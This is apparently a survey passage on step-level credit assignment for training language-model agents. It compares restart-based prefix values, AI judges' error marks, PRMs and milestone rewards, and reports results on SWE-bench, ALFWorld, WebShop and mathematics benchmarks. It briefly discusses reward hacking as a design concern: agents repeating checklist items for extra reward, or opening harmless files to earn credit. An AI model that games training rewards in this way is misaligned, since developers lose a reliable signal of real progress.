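A binary search can locate the error with fewer checks than judging every step. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose this for teams of agents, following OmegaPRM, an earlier method for written reasoning. A judge checks the first half of the attempt. If it is still on track, the first error comes later, and if not, the error is in that half. The judge then halves the part that contains the error and checks the attempt from the start to the new midpoint, repeating this until one step is left. In the seven-step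 billing attempt, the judge would find the attempt faulty up to step 4 but sound up to steps 2 and 3, so step 4 is the first error. An attempt of 100 steps needs at most seven checks, because seven halvings are enough for up to 2⁷ = 128 steps.

Binary search works only if the verdict changes once, from sound to faulty. Suppose an agent makes a bad edit at step 10 of 64, undoes it at step 20 and makes a fatal mistake at step 50. The check at step 32 finds nothing wrong, so the search moves to the second half and ends at step 50. If the agent makes the same two mistakes but undoes the edit at step 40, the check at step 32 finds a fault, and the search ends at step 10. OmegaPRM also labels everything after the located error as invalid, which in the second case would include the repair. Yang and colleagues want a second judge to assess later steps by whether they bring the attempt back on track,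 but their paper is purely theoretical.

In some kinds of work, agents often recover from errors. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents solved the task 72% of the time after a first error, because failing tests revealed the error. Terminal agents did so only 19% of the time. Unreliable checks also make it harder to locate the step where an attempt failed. If each of seven checks is independently right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

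### Measuring the chance of success at each step

All of these methods except the one that compares two versions of a model depend on someone reading the attempt and forming an opinion. Shen and colleagues replaced the opinion with the prefix value, which they measured by restarting the agent. If h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, and the agent may take B steps in total, the prefix value is

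$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{this agent},\ B - t \text{ steps left})$$

The drop at a step is the value before it minus the value after it:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

At the start, the value is the agent's success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero, so the drops add up to that success rate. Suppose the billing agent has a 25% chance of success at the start, 40% after it reproduces the bug, 5% after it blames the discount and 0% at the end. Reproducing the bug helped, so its drop is −15 points. Blaming the discount has a drop of 35 points and the rest of the run has a drop of 5, so the three drops add up to 25 points.

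The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop in value. The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which a statistical upper limit on the value stays at or below 15%. In practice, a step meets this threshold if all 24 restarts from it fail, but not if even one succeeds.

The experiment used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. An agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B attempted each task eight times, with at most 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues took their failed attempts from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because it could solve these tasks but failed each more than once.

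To restart from the middle of a run, they repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and compared every output with the original. They dropped a run if any output differed, for example because a command printed a random token. About three quarters of the runs passed this check, and the study included 47 failed runs.

The team first restarted each run eight times from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where the value fell by at least 25 points between neighbouring tested steps, they repeatedly halved the interval to narrow the drop to a single step if they could. They then added restarts around the largest drop, around the suspected point of no return, and on both sides of each step that an AI judge had marked. This took about 331 restarts per run, and 15,576 in all. They repeated the procedure on 60 failed runs by a weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B.

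### Where the judges' marks fell

Four OpenAI models served as judges and followed the Traverse instructions. On the 47 failed runs of the main agent they gave 188 answers:

| The judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| A step before the decisive step | 67 |
| The decisive step, or the short interval containing it | 7 |
| A later step, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| A step after the point of no return | 43 |
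| No mistake | 26 |

Counting each judge's reading of a run separately, 162 runs had a mark. A method that credited every step before the mark would have rewarded the decisive step in 88 of them and withheld credit too soon in another 67.

The agent's chances showed no measured drop at 66% of the marked steps, but with 16 restarts on each side of a mark, the team could detect a drop of about 30 points and would easily miss a small one. Some of these steps also came after the point of no return, when the agent had almost no chance of success left to lose. Even so, only 9 of the 162 marks fell on a step with a measured drop of 20 points or more. Results for the weaker agent were similar, with no drop at 63% of the marks and 14 of 240 answers on the decisive step.

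Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Task | What happened to the agent's chances | Where the judges put the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| matplotlib-25960 | Fell from 9 successes in 32 restarts to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent turned to the wrong part of the code | Three at step 17, where the agent spelled out its wrong diagnosis; one at step 49, a test run that passed |
| requests-6028 | Fell from 6 in 16 to 2 in 24 at step 25, when the agent wrote a script to test a wrong idea | Two at step 24, where the agent adopted the idea; two at step 35, where it applied the fix |
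| django-16938 | Fell from 7 in 32 to 1 in 32 at step 11, when a test script crashed | Two at step 11; one at step 16; one found no mistake |
| sympy-13877 | Declined over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a wrong idea | Two at step 7, where the idea appeared; two at step 34, where the agent applied the fix |

In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Reads, such as opening or searching a file, made up 81% of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps, so reading is not especially dangerous. The interpretation the agent adopts at the decisive step seems to be what matters. The judges put 31% of their marks on edits, where a wrong idea becomes visible, but only 6% of the decisive steps were edits. The Traverse rules probably contribute to this mismatch, because they exclude passive reads unless the accompanying thought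 is itself a wrong decision.

The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, came closest to the drops. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of their marks, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step. But each also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs by the main agent and in all 10 by the weaker agent. The instructions defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong result, so a mistake that the agent later repaired should not have counted. The two older judges, GPT-5.5 and o3, marked a mistake in only three or four of the ten successful runs in each set, but they found none in about a quarter of the main agent's failures and usually changed their answers when asked again.

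A software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 read 30 of the failed runs and the main agent's 10 successful ones under conditions meant for human annotators. They were much more restrained, with one false alarm between them. Yet the agent's chances of success did not drop at 5 of the engineer's 10 testable marks, or at 9 of Claude's 12. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to one company's models or one prompt.

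Shen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a controller abandoned runs partway and started afresh. Restarting at points chosen from the measured values would have raised success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the judges marked would have lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts at the points chosen from the measured values, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

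This comparison is less relevant to prefix credit than it seems, because it penalizes the judges for every successful run they mark but assumes that the measured values never interrupt a run that is about to succeed. With prefix credit, the failed attempts are already identified, so false alarms on successful runs would do no harm. On failed runs alone, restarting at the points marked by the GPT-6 judges led to success 32% of the time, slightly more than the 29% for the measured points, because the judges' marks triggered a restart in more of the runs.

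### How far to trust the measured step

The measurements are noisy too. Shen and colleagues treated their fitted curves as the truth, simulated the restarts and checked how often their own procedure would find the largest drop. It found the exact step in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. Even a perfect judge would therefore have matched the measured step in perhaps 50 of the 188 answers, which is still far more than the seven that did match. Only 13 of the 47 real decisive steps had at least 32 restarts at both ends of the interval. The study is better evidence that judges mark steps where little is lost than that any particular step was decisive.

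A prefix value also depends on the agent and its step limit. A stronger agent might recover easily from a position in which this one always fails. About 31% of the restarted runs used up their remaining steps, so some late drops reflect too few steps rather than a bad decision. In ten of the runs, the team gave the agent the full 100 steps at each restart, and the decisive step moved later in four. For the weaker agent, it moved later in all ten. Leaving out the runs that had originally hit the limit did not weaken the result about the judges, though. In the full set, 81% of the judges' marks fell after the decisive step or on a step without a drop, compared with 85% when those runs were left out.

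Both agents use Qwen models and the same surrounding software, and worked on the same kind of task. The four main judges come from one vendor. The method also needs an environment it can restore exactly, which rules out tasks such as sending emails. Oh and colleagues make the same point about repeated restarts in general.

Restarting the agent from each step can't locate the failure on a task the agent never solves, because its success rate is zero at every step and there is no drop to find. This limits the method's use in training, since those are the tasks on which outcome rewards give no signal and developers would most like to credit a good beginning. A human reader might still recognise useful early work in such an attempt, but restarting the same agent can't confirm it.

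### When there is no single step

Shen and colleagues classify a failure as sudden (a "cliff") if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and as gradual ("erosion") otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were sudden and 30 were gradual. The weaker agent had 20 sudden and 40 gradual failures. The point of no return typically came 13 steps after the decisive step in gradual failures, compared with 2 in sudden ones.

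In the sympy run, the agent succeeded in 75% of restarts after step 5. Its estimated chance of success was 62% after step 7, 38% after step 17, and almost zero by step 28. The largest single drop accounted for only a fifth of the loss. A reader could reasonably place the failure at step 7, where the agent formed the wrong idea, or at a later step, where it should have abandoned that idea given the evidence against it.

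In a written proof, "the first error" has a clear meaning even when people struggle to find it, because each line is either false or not. When an agent's chances decline gradually, which step counts as the first error depends mostly on the rule the annotators follow. A binary search would also depend on a chosen rule, since it would return the step where the chance of success falls below a threshold its designer picked, and a different threshold would give a different step.

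If a training method cuts off credit for the sympy run at step 7, it treats the next ten steps as worthless, although the agent could still have succeeded more than a third of the time after them. If it cuts off credit at step 28, it rewards all the steps over which the agent's chance of success fell. The measured values would allow credit to shrink gradually instead, but measuring them takes about 276 restarts per failed run, not counting those used to test the judges' marks, and training an agent produces thousands of failed runs.

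## When can a prefix be credited without locating the error?

Restarting every failed run hundreds of times is impractical for most developers, but they may not need to know where a run went wrong to credit its early steps. The billing agent's script, for example, reproduces the bug whatever the agent did afterwards. Such evidence about the prefix alone can come from four sources. The rules may guarantee that no valid step makes the task unsolvable. The agent may succeed when it restarts from the prefix. A successful attempt may have passed through the same state. Or the environment may confirm that the agent has completed part of the task.

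### When no valid step can lose the solution

In school algebra, sound steps never change the solution. A student who has made only sound steps can therefore still solve the exercise, however odd those steps are, and a grader can know this without reading the rest of the student's work.

The argument requires a way to check each step and a guarantee that the solution can still be reached after any sound step. Tasks in which every action can be undone provide that guarantee, because the agent can always return to the start. A step limit removes it. For example, solving 5x + 6 = 7x one operation at a time takes at least three lines, so a student allowed only three will run out if they first double both sides, even though that step is sound.

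Planning puzzles allow the same kind of check for language models, because a simulator can determine which actions the rules permit. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use one to improve plans for mazes, block stacking and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. Their method, L-ICL (localized in-context learning), has three steps:

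1. The model writes a plan along with its reasoning, in a format that resembles the record of a running program. One entry might list the moves available from a certain square.
2. The simulator replays the plan from the start and stops at the first action that the rules forbid, such as walking through a wall. It ignores the rest, since an impossible move leads to no defined position.
3. The correct entry for that point, for example the moves that really are available from the square, goes into the prompt as a short example.

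L-ICL changes the model's prompt over 60 training problems. After that, the prompt stays fixed and the model plans without the simulator. On a small grid with two rooms, the share of DeepSeek V3's plans that were valid rose from 40% to 89%. About 2,000 characters of corrections worked much better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, which led to success in 9% of cases. L-ICL doesn't train the model with rewards, but a reward could use the same check, since the simulator has confirmed that the rules permit every action before the first forbidden one.

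How much that confirmation is worth depends on the puzzle:

| Puzzle, after 60 training problems | Can the agent undo its actions? | Valid plans | Valid plans that reach the goal, as a share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room grid | Yes | 89% | 89% |
| Stacking five blocks | Yes | 68% | 66% |
| Maze | Yes | 40% | 21% |
| Sokoban with one box | Not always | 46% | 20% |

The rules of Sokoban let a worker push a box into a corner, but the worker can never get it out. Kumar and Cohen point out that an example marking a push as valid doesn't show that the puzzle becomes unsolvable three moves later. On one Sokoban grid, L-ICL with more training problems reduced the share of valid plans that entered an unsolvable position from 50% to 10%.

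In the maze, by contrast, no move can make the goal unreachable. Every step of the valid plans that failed was therefore sound, and the plans must have ended somewhere other than the goal. This happened even though L-ICL also corrected permitted moves that were not on a shortest route. Making those corrections requires a program that can already solve the puzzle.

### When the agent can still succeed

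If an agent restarts from the end of a prefix and succeeds even once, the task was not yet lost at that point, provided that the test for success is reliable. Failures show much less. When all n restarts fail, a standard upper limit on the agent's true chance of success (the one-sided 95% Wilson bound) is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.645$$

Eight failures in eight restarts are still compatible with about a 25% chance of success. It takes 52 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on that chance below 5%. If the billing agent failed eight times after reproducing the bug, a developer could not conclude that the script was a bad start.

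Researchers often use restarts to label training data for a PRM. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The agent makes several new attempts from the state after each action, 16 in the paper's experiments. If any of them succeeds, the action is labeled 1; otherwise it is labeled 0. A label of 1 shows only that the agent can still succeed from that state. An action that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 10% would still be labeled 1 about 81% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds.

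Xi and colleagues prefer a method without restarts. They train the PRM on complete attempts, and the target for each step combines the final result with the PRM's own predictions for later steps. The PRM learns to predict both the chance of success after an action (promise) and how much that chance changed from the step before (progress). On WebShop, the restart method used 1.9 times as many tokens. When the two PRMs guided a search over possible actions, the agent succeeded on 76% of tasks with the new method and 70.5% with restart labels, a difference of only five or six tasks in a test of 100. Most of their results concern choosing between actions at test time, but they also tried the PRM as a training reward in two other environments, where it led to steadier improvement than the alternatives.

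Choudhury's PRM, also called AgentPRM, gets its labels from repeated attempts at the same task. An action's value is the average result of all attempts that took it after the same history. Over three rounds of training, with 10,000 attempts in each, a small model's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 88.1%.

But attempts soon diverge, and late in a long one the average may cover only one result, which is zero if the attempt failed. The PRM can still score a step highly if the step resembles those in successful attempts, but that score is a guess, and training tends to move the agent towards actions on which the guess is wrong. Choudhury gives this and too little training data as explanations for the run in which the PRM's scores kept rising while the success rate fell. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all their scores rose.

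Where a task has a short, known answer, a program can estimate progress without any additional attempts. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents that search through documents to answer difficult questions. After each tool call, such as a search or opening a page, a frozen copy of the original model processes everything the agent has seen. The program then measures how probable this copy finds the correct answer. If ℓ_k is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, and ε is a small constant, the remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

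$$d_k = -\ell_k + \varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A page that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap shrinks from 5 to 2.5 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Shrinking the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. A repeated search that adds nothing earns zero, and a misleading page earns negative credit. The credits for all the calls add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't earn more by making the same progress in smaller steps.

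A search may return only a link, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call some credit for the progress made by the next few calls, and they add part of the final result to the credit for the last calls. The credits then no longer add up exactly. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions, training raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. Both gains are measured against the untrained model, so they include any improvement that outcome rewards alone would have produced.

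TRACE approximates the prefix value, using a frozen model in place of the agent and the predictability of the answer in place of success. A page that lists the right name among twenty others makes that name more predictable, but the agent may still choose a different one. In software repair, many edits could fix the same bug, so measuring how predictable one particular fix has become would undervalue progress towards the others.

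### When successful attempts reached the same state

Other attempts at the same task can serve as restarts without requiring new runs. In the billing example, attempts A and C both found the rounding rule, but A fixed it and C mistyped the fix. If the two agents were in the same position when they found the rule, A's success shows that C could still have succeeded from that point, even if nobody has located the typo.

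*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GiGPO, which compares the actions an agent took from identical environment states across eight attempts at a task. An action's return is the final reward, reduced a little for each step between the action and that reward. Subtracting the average return for the state where the action was taken gives a step-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

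In Feng and colleagues' example, a shopping agent reaches the same page of search results several times. In one attempt it clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. If the return shrinks by 5% per step, the numbers could look like this:

| Action on the results page | Return | Step-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
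| Clicks the right item and buys it in the next step | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Clicks the wrong item and buys the right one three steps later | 0.86 | +0.26 |
| Clicks "next page" and never buys the product | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is right, though the wrong click still earns positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

GiGPO can't credit the good part of a failed attempt when only final success earns a reward. Every step of a failed attempt has a return of zero, and the average return for a state can't be below zero, so the step-level advantage is zero or negative. The advantage for the whole attempt is also zero or negative. GiGPO compares the choices made from a shared state and gives no credit for reaching that state. In the billing example, it would penalize C's typo more precisely but would not reward C for finding the rounding rule.

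With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the more precise comparison still raised success over GRPO, from 72.8% to 86.1% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% in WebShop. Another method, GraphGPO, comes closer to crediting the prefix. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GraphGPO as joining all the attempts into a map of states and scoring each move by how it relates to the successful end states. A move towards success could then earn credit even in an attempt that later failed.

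All this requires successful attempts for comparison. Zhang and colleagues sampled attempts by a small model early in training and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts, none succeeded.

It also requires that the states really match. Two agents may be on the same results page when one has already rejected the first item and the other hasn't looked at it. Their histories, which the page doesn't show, affect both what they click next and whether they succeed. Zhang's survey includes a constructed case in which the recorded text, actions and results are the same in two possible worlds, but an action raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in one and lowers it by 50 in the other. No method that uses only those records could determine whether the action deserves credit or blame.

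Identical states are common in a text game with a few rooms. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. Identical states would be much rarer in software repair, where two agents will seldom edit a file in exactly the same way. If no state recurs, GiGPO gives the same advantages as GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, but that makes hidden differences between matched states more likely.

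### When the environment confirms a milestone

Suppose an ALFWorld agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The game reports when the agent picks up the mug and when the mug is hot. The task requires both steps, and the agent has still completed them if it makes a mistake later.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, build a training method called BEACON on such events. A hand-written program detects the milestones and divides each attempt into segments that end at them. If a segment ends with a milestone at step t_k, the reward for an earlier step t in that segment is

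$$r_t = R \cdot \gamma^{\,t_k - t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

where R is the reward for the milestone itself. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing. If the agent picks up the mug at step 4, heats it at step 7 and fails at step 12, and R is 1, the rewards are:

| Steps | Rewards |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.86, 0.90, 0.95, 1 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.90, 0.95, 1 |
| 8 to 12 | 0 |

BEACON compares these rewards only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so later failures don't distort the comparison. It then adds the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

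During ordinary GRPO training in ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues found that 39% to 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON succeeded in 91.4% of tasks, compared with 72.8% under GRPO and 86.1% under GiGPO. On the longest tasks it reached 92.9%, compared with 53.5% under GRPO. They used a single random seed and 128 evaluation samples, so small differences mean little, but the gap between BEACON and GRPO on the longest tasks is large.

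They also compared different ways of dividing the credit:

| Version of the method | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% |
| Detector misses half of the milestones | 82.8% |
| Only the milestone step earns the reward | 81.2% |
| Random steps in place of milestones | 74.2% |
| GRPO, with no milestone reward | 72.8% |
| All steps before a milestone earn the same reward | 71.8% |
| No advantage for the whole attempt | 23.4% |

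In the game, giving equal credit to every step leading to a milestone worked no better than giving no milestone credit. Reaching a milestone showed that the agent had achieved something, but not that each step had contributed to it. In WebShop, equal credit did better than GRPO (64.1% against 56.8%), so the result may depend on how many unnecessary steps an agent takes on the way to a milestone.

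The collapse to 23.4% happened when only the milestones earned credit. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can then learn ways of reaching a milestone that make it fail later. In WebShop, the same change left success at 67.9%, still above GRPO. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they rewarded the turns before the first error. Performance rose slightly in ALFWorld but fell sharply in WebShop. The results probably differ because BEACON's shopping milestones are page changes that bring the agent closer to the target product, whereas Chen and colleagues' earlier protocol also rewarded correct browsing that brought it no closer.

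BEACON assumes that what happens after a milestone depends only on the state at that point, not on how the agent got there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true when the agent has limited time or resources. For example, an agent that reaches a milestone such as picking up a mug at step 28 of 30 has almost no chance of finishing.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TRCA, extends the idea of milestones to include finding information. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. During training, a program compares the checklist with what changed after each action. Actions can earn credit for revealing relevant evidence or completing a required operation, and they lose credit if the environment can't execute them. TRCA groups similar situations as GiGPO does, but the credit comes from the checklist, so TRCA can assign it even when every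 attempt fails.

An agent could try to earn more reward by satisfying the same item repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues therefore give 80% of an item's value only the first time the agent satisfies it, and the other 20% every time. If an item is worth 0.25, the agent earns 0.25 the first time and 0.05 for each repetition. Removing the reward for repetitions lowered success in ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

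Zhang and colleagues report that human annotators and an AI judge found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. That figure includes actions that merely executed properly, so the share that helped may be smaller.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA and GraphGPO scored about the same in ALFWorld (92.0% and 91.7%), and TRCA was slightly ahead in WebShop (78.4% to 75.5%). The size of the gain over GRPO is harder to establish because GRPO's reported WebShop scores differ widely. Zhang and colleagues report 71.4%, higher than GiGPO in the same experiments, while Feng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both list 56.8% with the same base model. BEACON's 75.6% is almost 19 points above the lower GRPO score but only about 4 above the higher one, so part of the apparent benefit of step-level credit in WebShop may reflect a weakly trained baseline.

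### Turning a tutor's verdicts into credit

A tutoring system such as IDEAS also judges a step without knowing what the student will do next. Its verdicts suggest a simple rule for training:

| Verdict | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Full | The step follows a strategy that leads to the solution |
| Similar | None | The student has hardly moved |
| Detour | Little or none | The step is sound, but no strategy the tutor knows calls for it |
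| Correct, rule unknown | Abstain | The step could be a shortcut or a lucky mistake |
| Buggy rule or unknown mistake | Stop | Later steps may rest on the mistake |

Giving a step no credit is different from abstaining, because a step with no credit scores below the group's average and the model becomes less likely to repeat it. To abstain, the program has to leave the step out of the average and set its step-level advantage to zero, so that only the attempt's outcome affects whether the model learns to repeat the step. A developer who doesn't want to discourage detours could treat them the same way.

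A step can be valid without bringing the solution closer, so checking validity isn't enough. A program could also recalculate the number of steps remaining after each step and reward any reduction, a form of potential-based shaping. In 5x + 6 = 7x, subtracting 5x from both sides would earn two units because it cuts the remaining steps from four to two, while doubling both sides would earn none.

Permanently ending credit after an invalid step is too strict for agents that can repair their mistakes. A training program could instead suspend credit and resume it once the agent has undone the damage.

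The rule at first seems to work well for the billing agent. Searching for "invoice", opening the file that adds up the totals and reproducing the bug are normal ways to begin a repair, so they get full credit. The conclusion about the discount in step 4 is a thought that no program can check, and the edit in step 5 is valid code that may or may not be right, so the rule leaves both unscored. Running the tests in step 6 was sensible even though two of them failed.

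But the rule judges each step by its form, and a step of the right form can still do harm if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the agent got the discount theory from opening the totals file, which lowered its chance of success from 25% to 20%, and the script that reproduced the bug then raised it to 40%. Both steps would get full credit. A tutor would have had no reason to object to the decisive step in Shen and colleagues' matplotlib run, since looking at code is sound and an engineer might well have looked in the same place.

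The guarantee from algebra doesn't apply here, even though reading a file leaves the project unchanged. The text and the agent's own conclusions stay in its context and influence later steps, even after it closes the file. Checking for milestones doesn't solve the problem either. A checklist like TRCA's could reasonably include "Finds the code that calculates the totals", and the environment would confirm that item just as the agent began to go wrong.

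A developer who has the accepted fix for a training task could treat reading the files it changes as expected and all other reading as a detour. The totals file would then get little credit. But an engineer often has to read several files to find the one that matters, and an agent trained this way might learn to guess the location without looking. Abstaining on most reads would be safer, but the training signal would then provide little information about reading, which takes up most of an agent's steps.

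### Valid, winnable and helpful

Arguments for prefix credit often move between three claims: that every step so far is valid, that the agent can still win, and that each step helped. These can come apart in a single step:

| Latest step | Valid? | Can the agent still win? | Did the step help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student doubles both sides of an equation | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Sokoban worker pushes a box into a corner | Yes | No | No |
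| The billing agent wrongly blames the discount | No | Yes, with a 5% chance | No |
| A web agent leaves a page to log in so that it can post a comment there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Xi and colleagues use the login example to show that a necessary step can take an agent away from the page it needs. Distance from the goal is therefore a poor test of whether a step helped, unless the program measuring it accounts for the login.

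A prefix can also help overall even if one of its steps does harm. If the billing agent's chance of success goes from 25% to 20% and then to 40%, the prefix raises it by 15 points, but rewarding all the steps equally would also encourage the step that lowered it by 5.

Whether a step helped also depends on the alternative. Opening the totals file is better than opening the project's licence text but worse than opening the file with the rounding rule. Zhang's survey therefore defines an action's causal credit as the difference in expected results between that action and a stated alternative, starting from the same restored state and continuing in the same way. The environment must be restored as well as the transcript, because replaying the transcript doesn't bring back deleted files or an expired login. By this standard, the scores from PRMs and AI judges are predictions that someone still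 has to check against such comparisons.

Each claim supports a different treatment. If the steps are valid, that is a reason not to punish them when the attempt fails, and a program can avoid doing so by setting their advantage to zero. If the agent can still win from the end of the prefix, that is a reasonable place to restart. Training should make the steps more likely only if there is some reason to believe they helped. Otherwise a coding agent could get credit for opening one harmless file after another until it reaches the step limit.

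## Does training on the steps before the first error help?

Five methods from 2026 locate an error in a failed attempt but differ in how they treat the steps before it. VPPO (verifiable prefix policy optimization), by Liu and colleagues, rewards those steps. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the model replace the error with a better step, then trains it to imitate the earlier steps and the new one. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to imitate everything in a failed run except the harmful steps. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the errors that an agent finds in its own attempts. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agent just before an error and gives no reward for what came earlier.

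If each method placed the billing agent's error at step 4, where the agent blamed the discount, it would treat the run like this:

| Method | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Steps 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | Rewards them, except the last part | Penalizes it | Penalizes them |
| InT | Imitates them | Imitates a corrected step instead | Drops them |
| Step Rejection Fine-Tuning | Imitates them | Skips it | Imitates those that a critic doesn't call harmful |
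| FAULT | Doesn't penalize them | Penalizes it | Penalizes only diagnosed errors |
| MiRL | Uses them as a starting point | Lets the agent try again | Lets the agent try again |

The experiments with VPPO and InT used mathematics problems. The other three used agents.

### Rewarding the good prefix in mathematics

Liu and colleagues first examined 3,000 wrong answers that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gave during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and an average of 34% of the steps came before that error.

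VPPO finds the error with an existing PRM that scores every step. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold on 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, where the true position of the error is known:

| Threshold | Right step | Too early | Too late | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 25% | 7% | 5% |
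| 0.9 | 59% | 34% | 5% | 3% |

Late marks are the main danger, because training then rewards false steps. If the PRM finds no error, VPPO gives the whole attempt zero. Liu and colleagues therefore count 93% of the marks at 0.8 as harmless. That is a little generous, since an early mark gives correct steps the same negative advantage as the mistake.

Liu and colleagues set α, the reward for a good prefix, to 0.5, half the reward for a correct attempt. An attempt that fails after a 34% good prefix therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17 to the group's average, m, which the method subtracts. For four attempts of this kind, the advantages are:

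| Successes | m | Successful attempts | Good prefixes | Rest of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.17 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.38 | +0.62 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.59 | +0.42 | −0.09 | −0.59 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.79 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

Training makes the correct openings of failed attempts more likely when fewer than about 40% of attempts succeed. Above that rate, it makes them less likely, though it discourages them less than the steps that follow. In the groups of eight attempts that Liu and colleagues used, a correct opening gets slightly positive credit when three attempts succeed and negative credit when four do.

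The rule counts a correct opening as half a solution, and on an easy question the model's average attempt scores higher than that, so the advantage is negative even though the PRM found nothing wrong with the steps. For Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues raised negative prefix advantages to zero, so the −0.29 in the last row would become 0. They argue that a stronger model writes better openings, which should not be penalized. The two weaker models did better without this change.

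The value of one half is a fixed setting, α, rather than an estimate of the chance of success from the prefix. A correct opening therefore counts as half a solution even if the model has only a 2% chance of succeeding from there. Results barely changed for α between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 33.0, below the 33.7 it reached with plain GRPO. When one attempt in four succeeds, an α of 0.9 gives the good prefixes an advantage of +0.42 and the successful attempt only +0.52, so finishing the solution adds little.

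### How large the gain is

Liu and colleagues tested three models on eight sets of mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO | VPPO with the other choice about negative prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
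| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 |

VPPO's gains over ordinary GRPO are 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 points. But VPPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which also improves GRPO slightly. Against that fairer baseline, the gains are 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points. They shrink to between 0.2 and 0.7 points if each model uses the less successful treatment of negative prefixes. Since the better treatment differed between models and seems to have been chosen using these same benchmarks, the true gain is probably between these last two sets of figures.

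VPPO scored below ordinary GRPO in three of the 24 comparisons: AMC 2023 (63.3 against 63.4) and Minerva (40.4 against 41.5) with the 8B model, and MATH-500 (88.0 against 88.5) with Qwen3-4B. Much of the 8B model's gain comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. On the other seven sets, the gain averaged about half a point.

The benefit is clearer when the model gets many tries. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of questions that the 8B model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.3% under GRPO to 59.9% under VPPO. For the two 4B models, the share rose by 3.5 and 2.5 points. This fits the argument that prefix credit preserves approaches that an outcome reward would suppress.

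Liu and colleagues also tested two older methods that combine a PRM's scores into one reward for the whole attempt. Both did worse than GRPO on the two base models, so the benefit seems to depend on giving different parts of an answer different credit.

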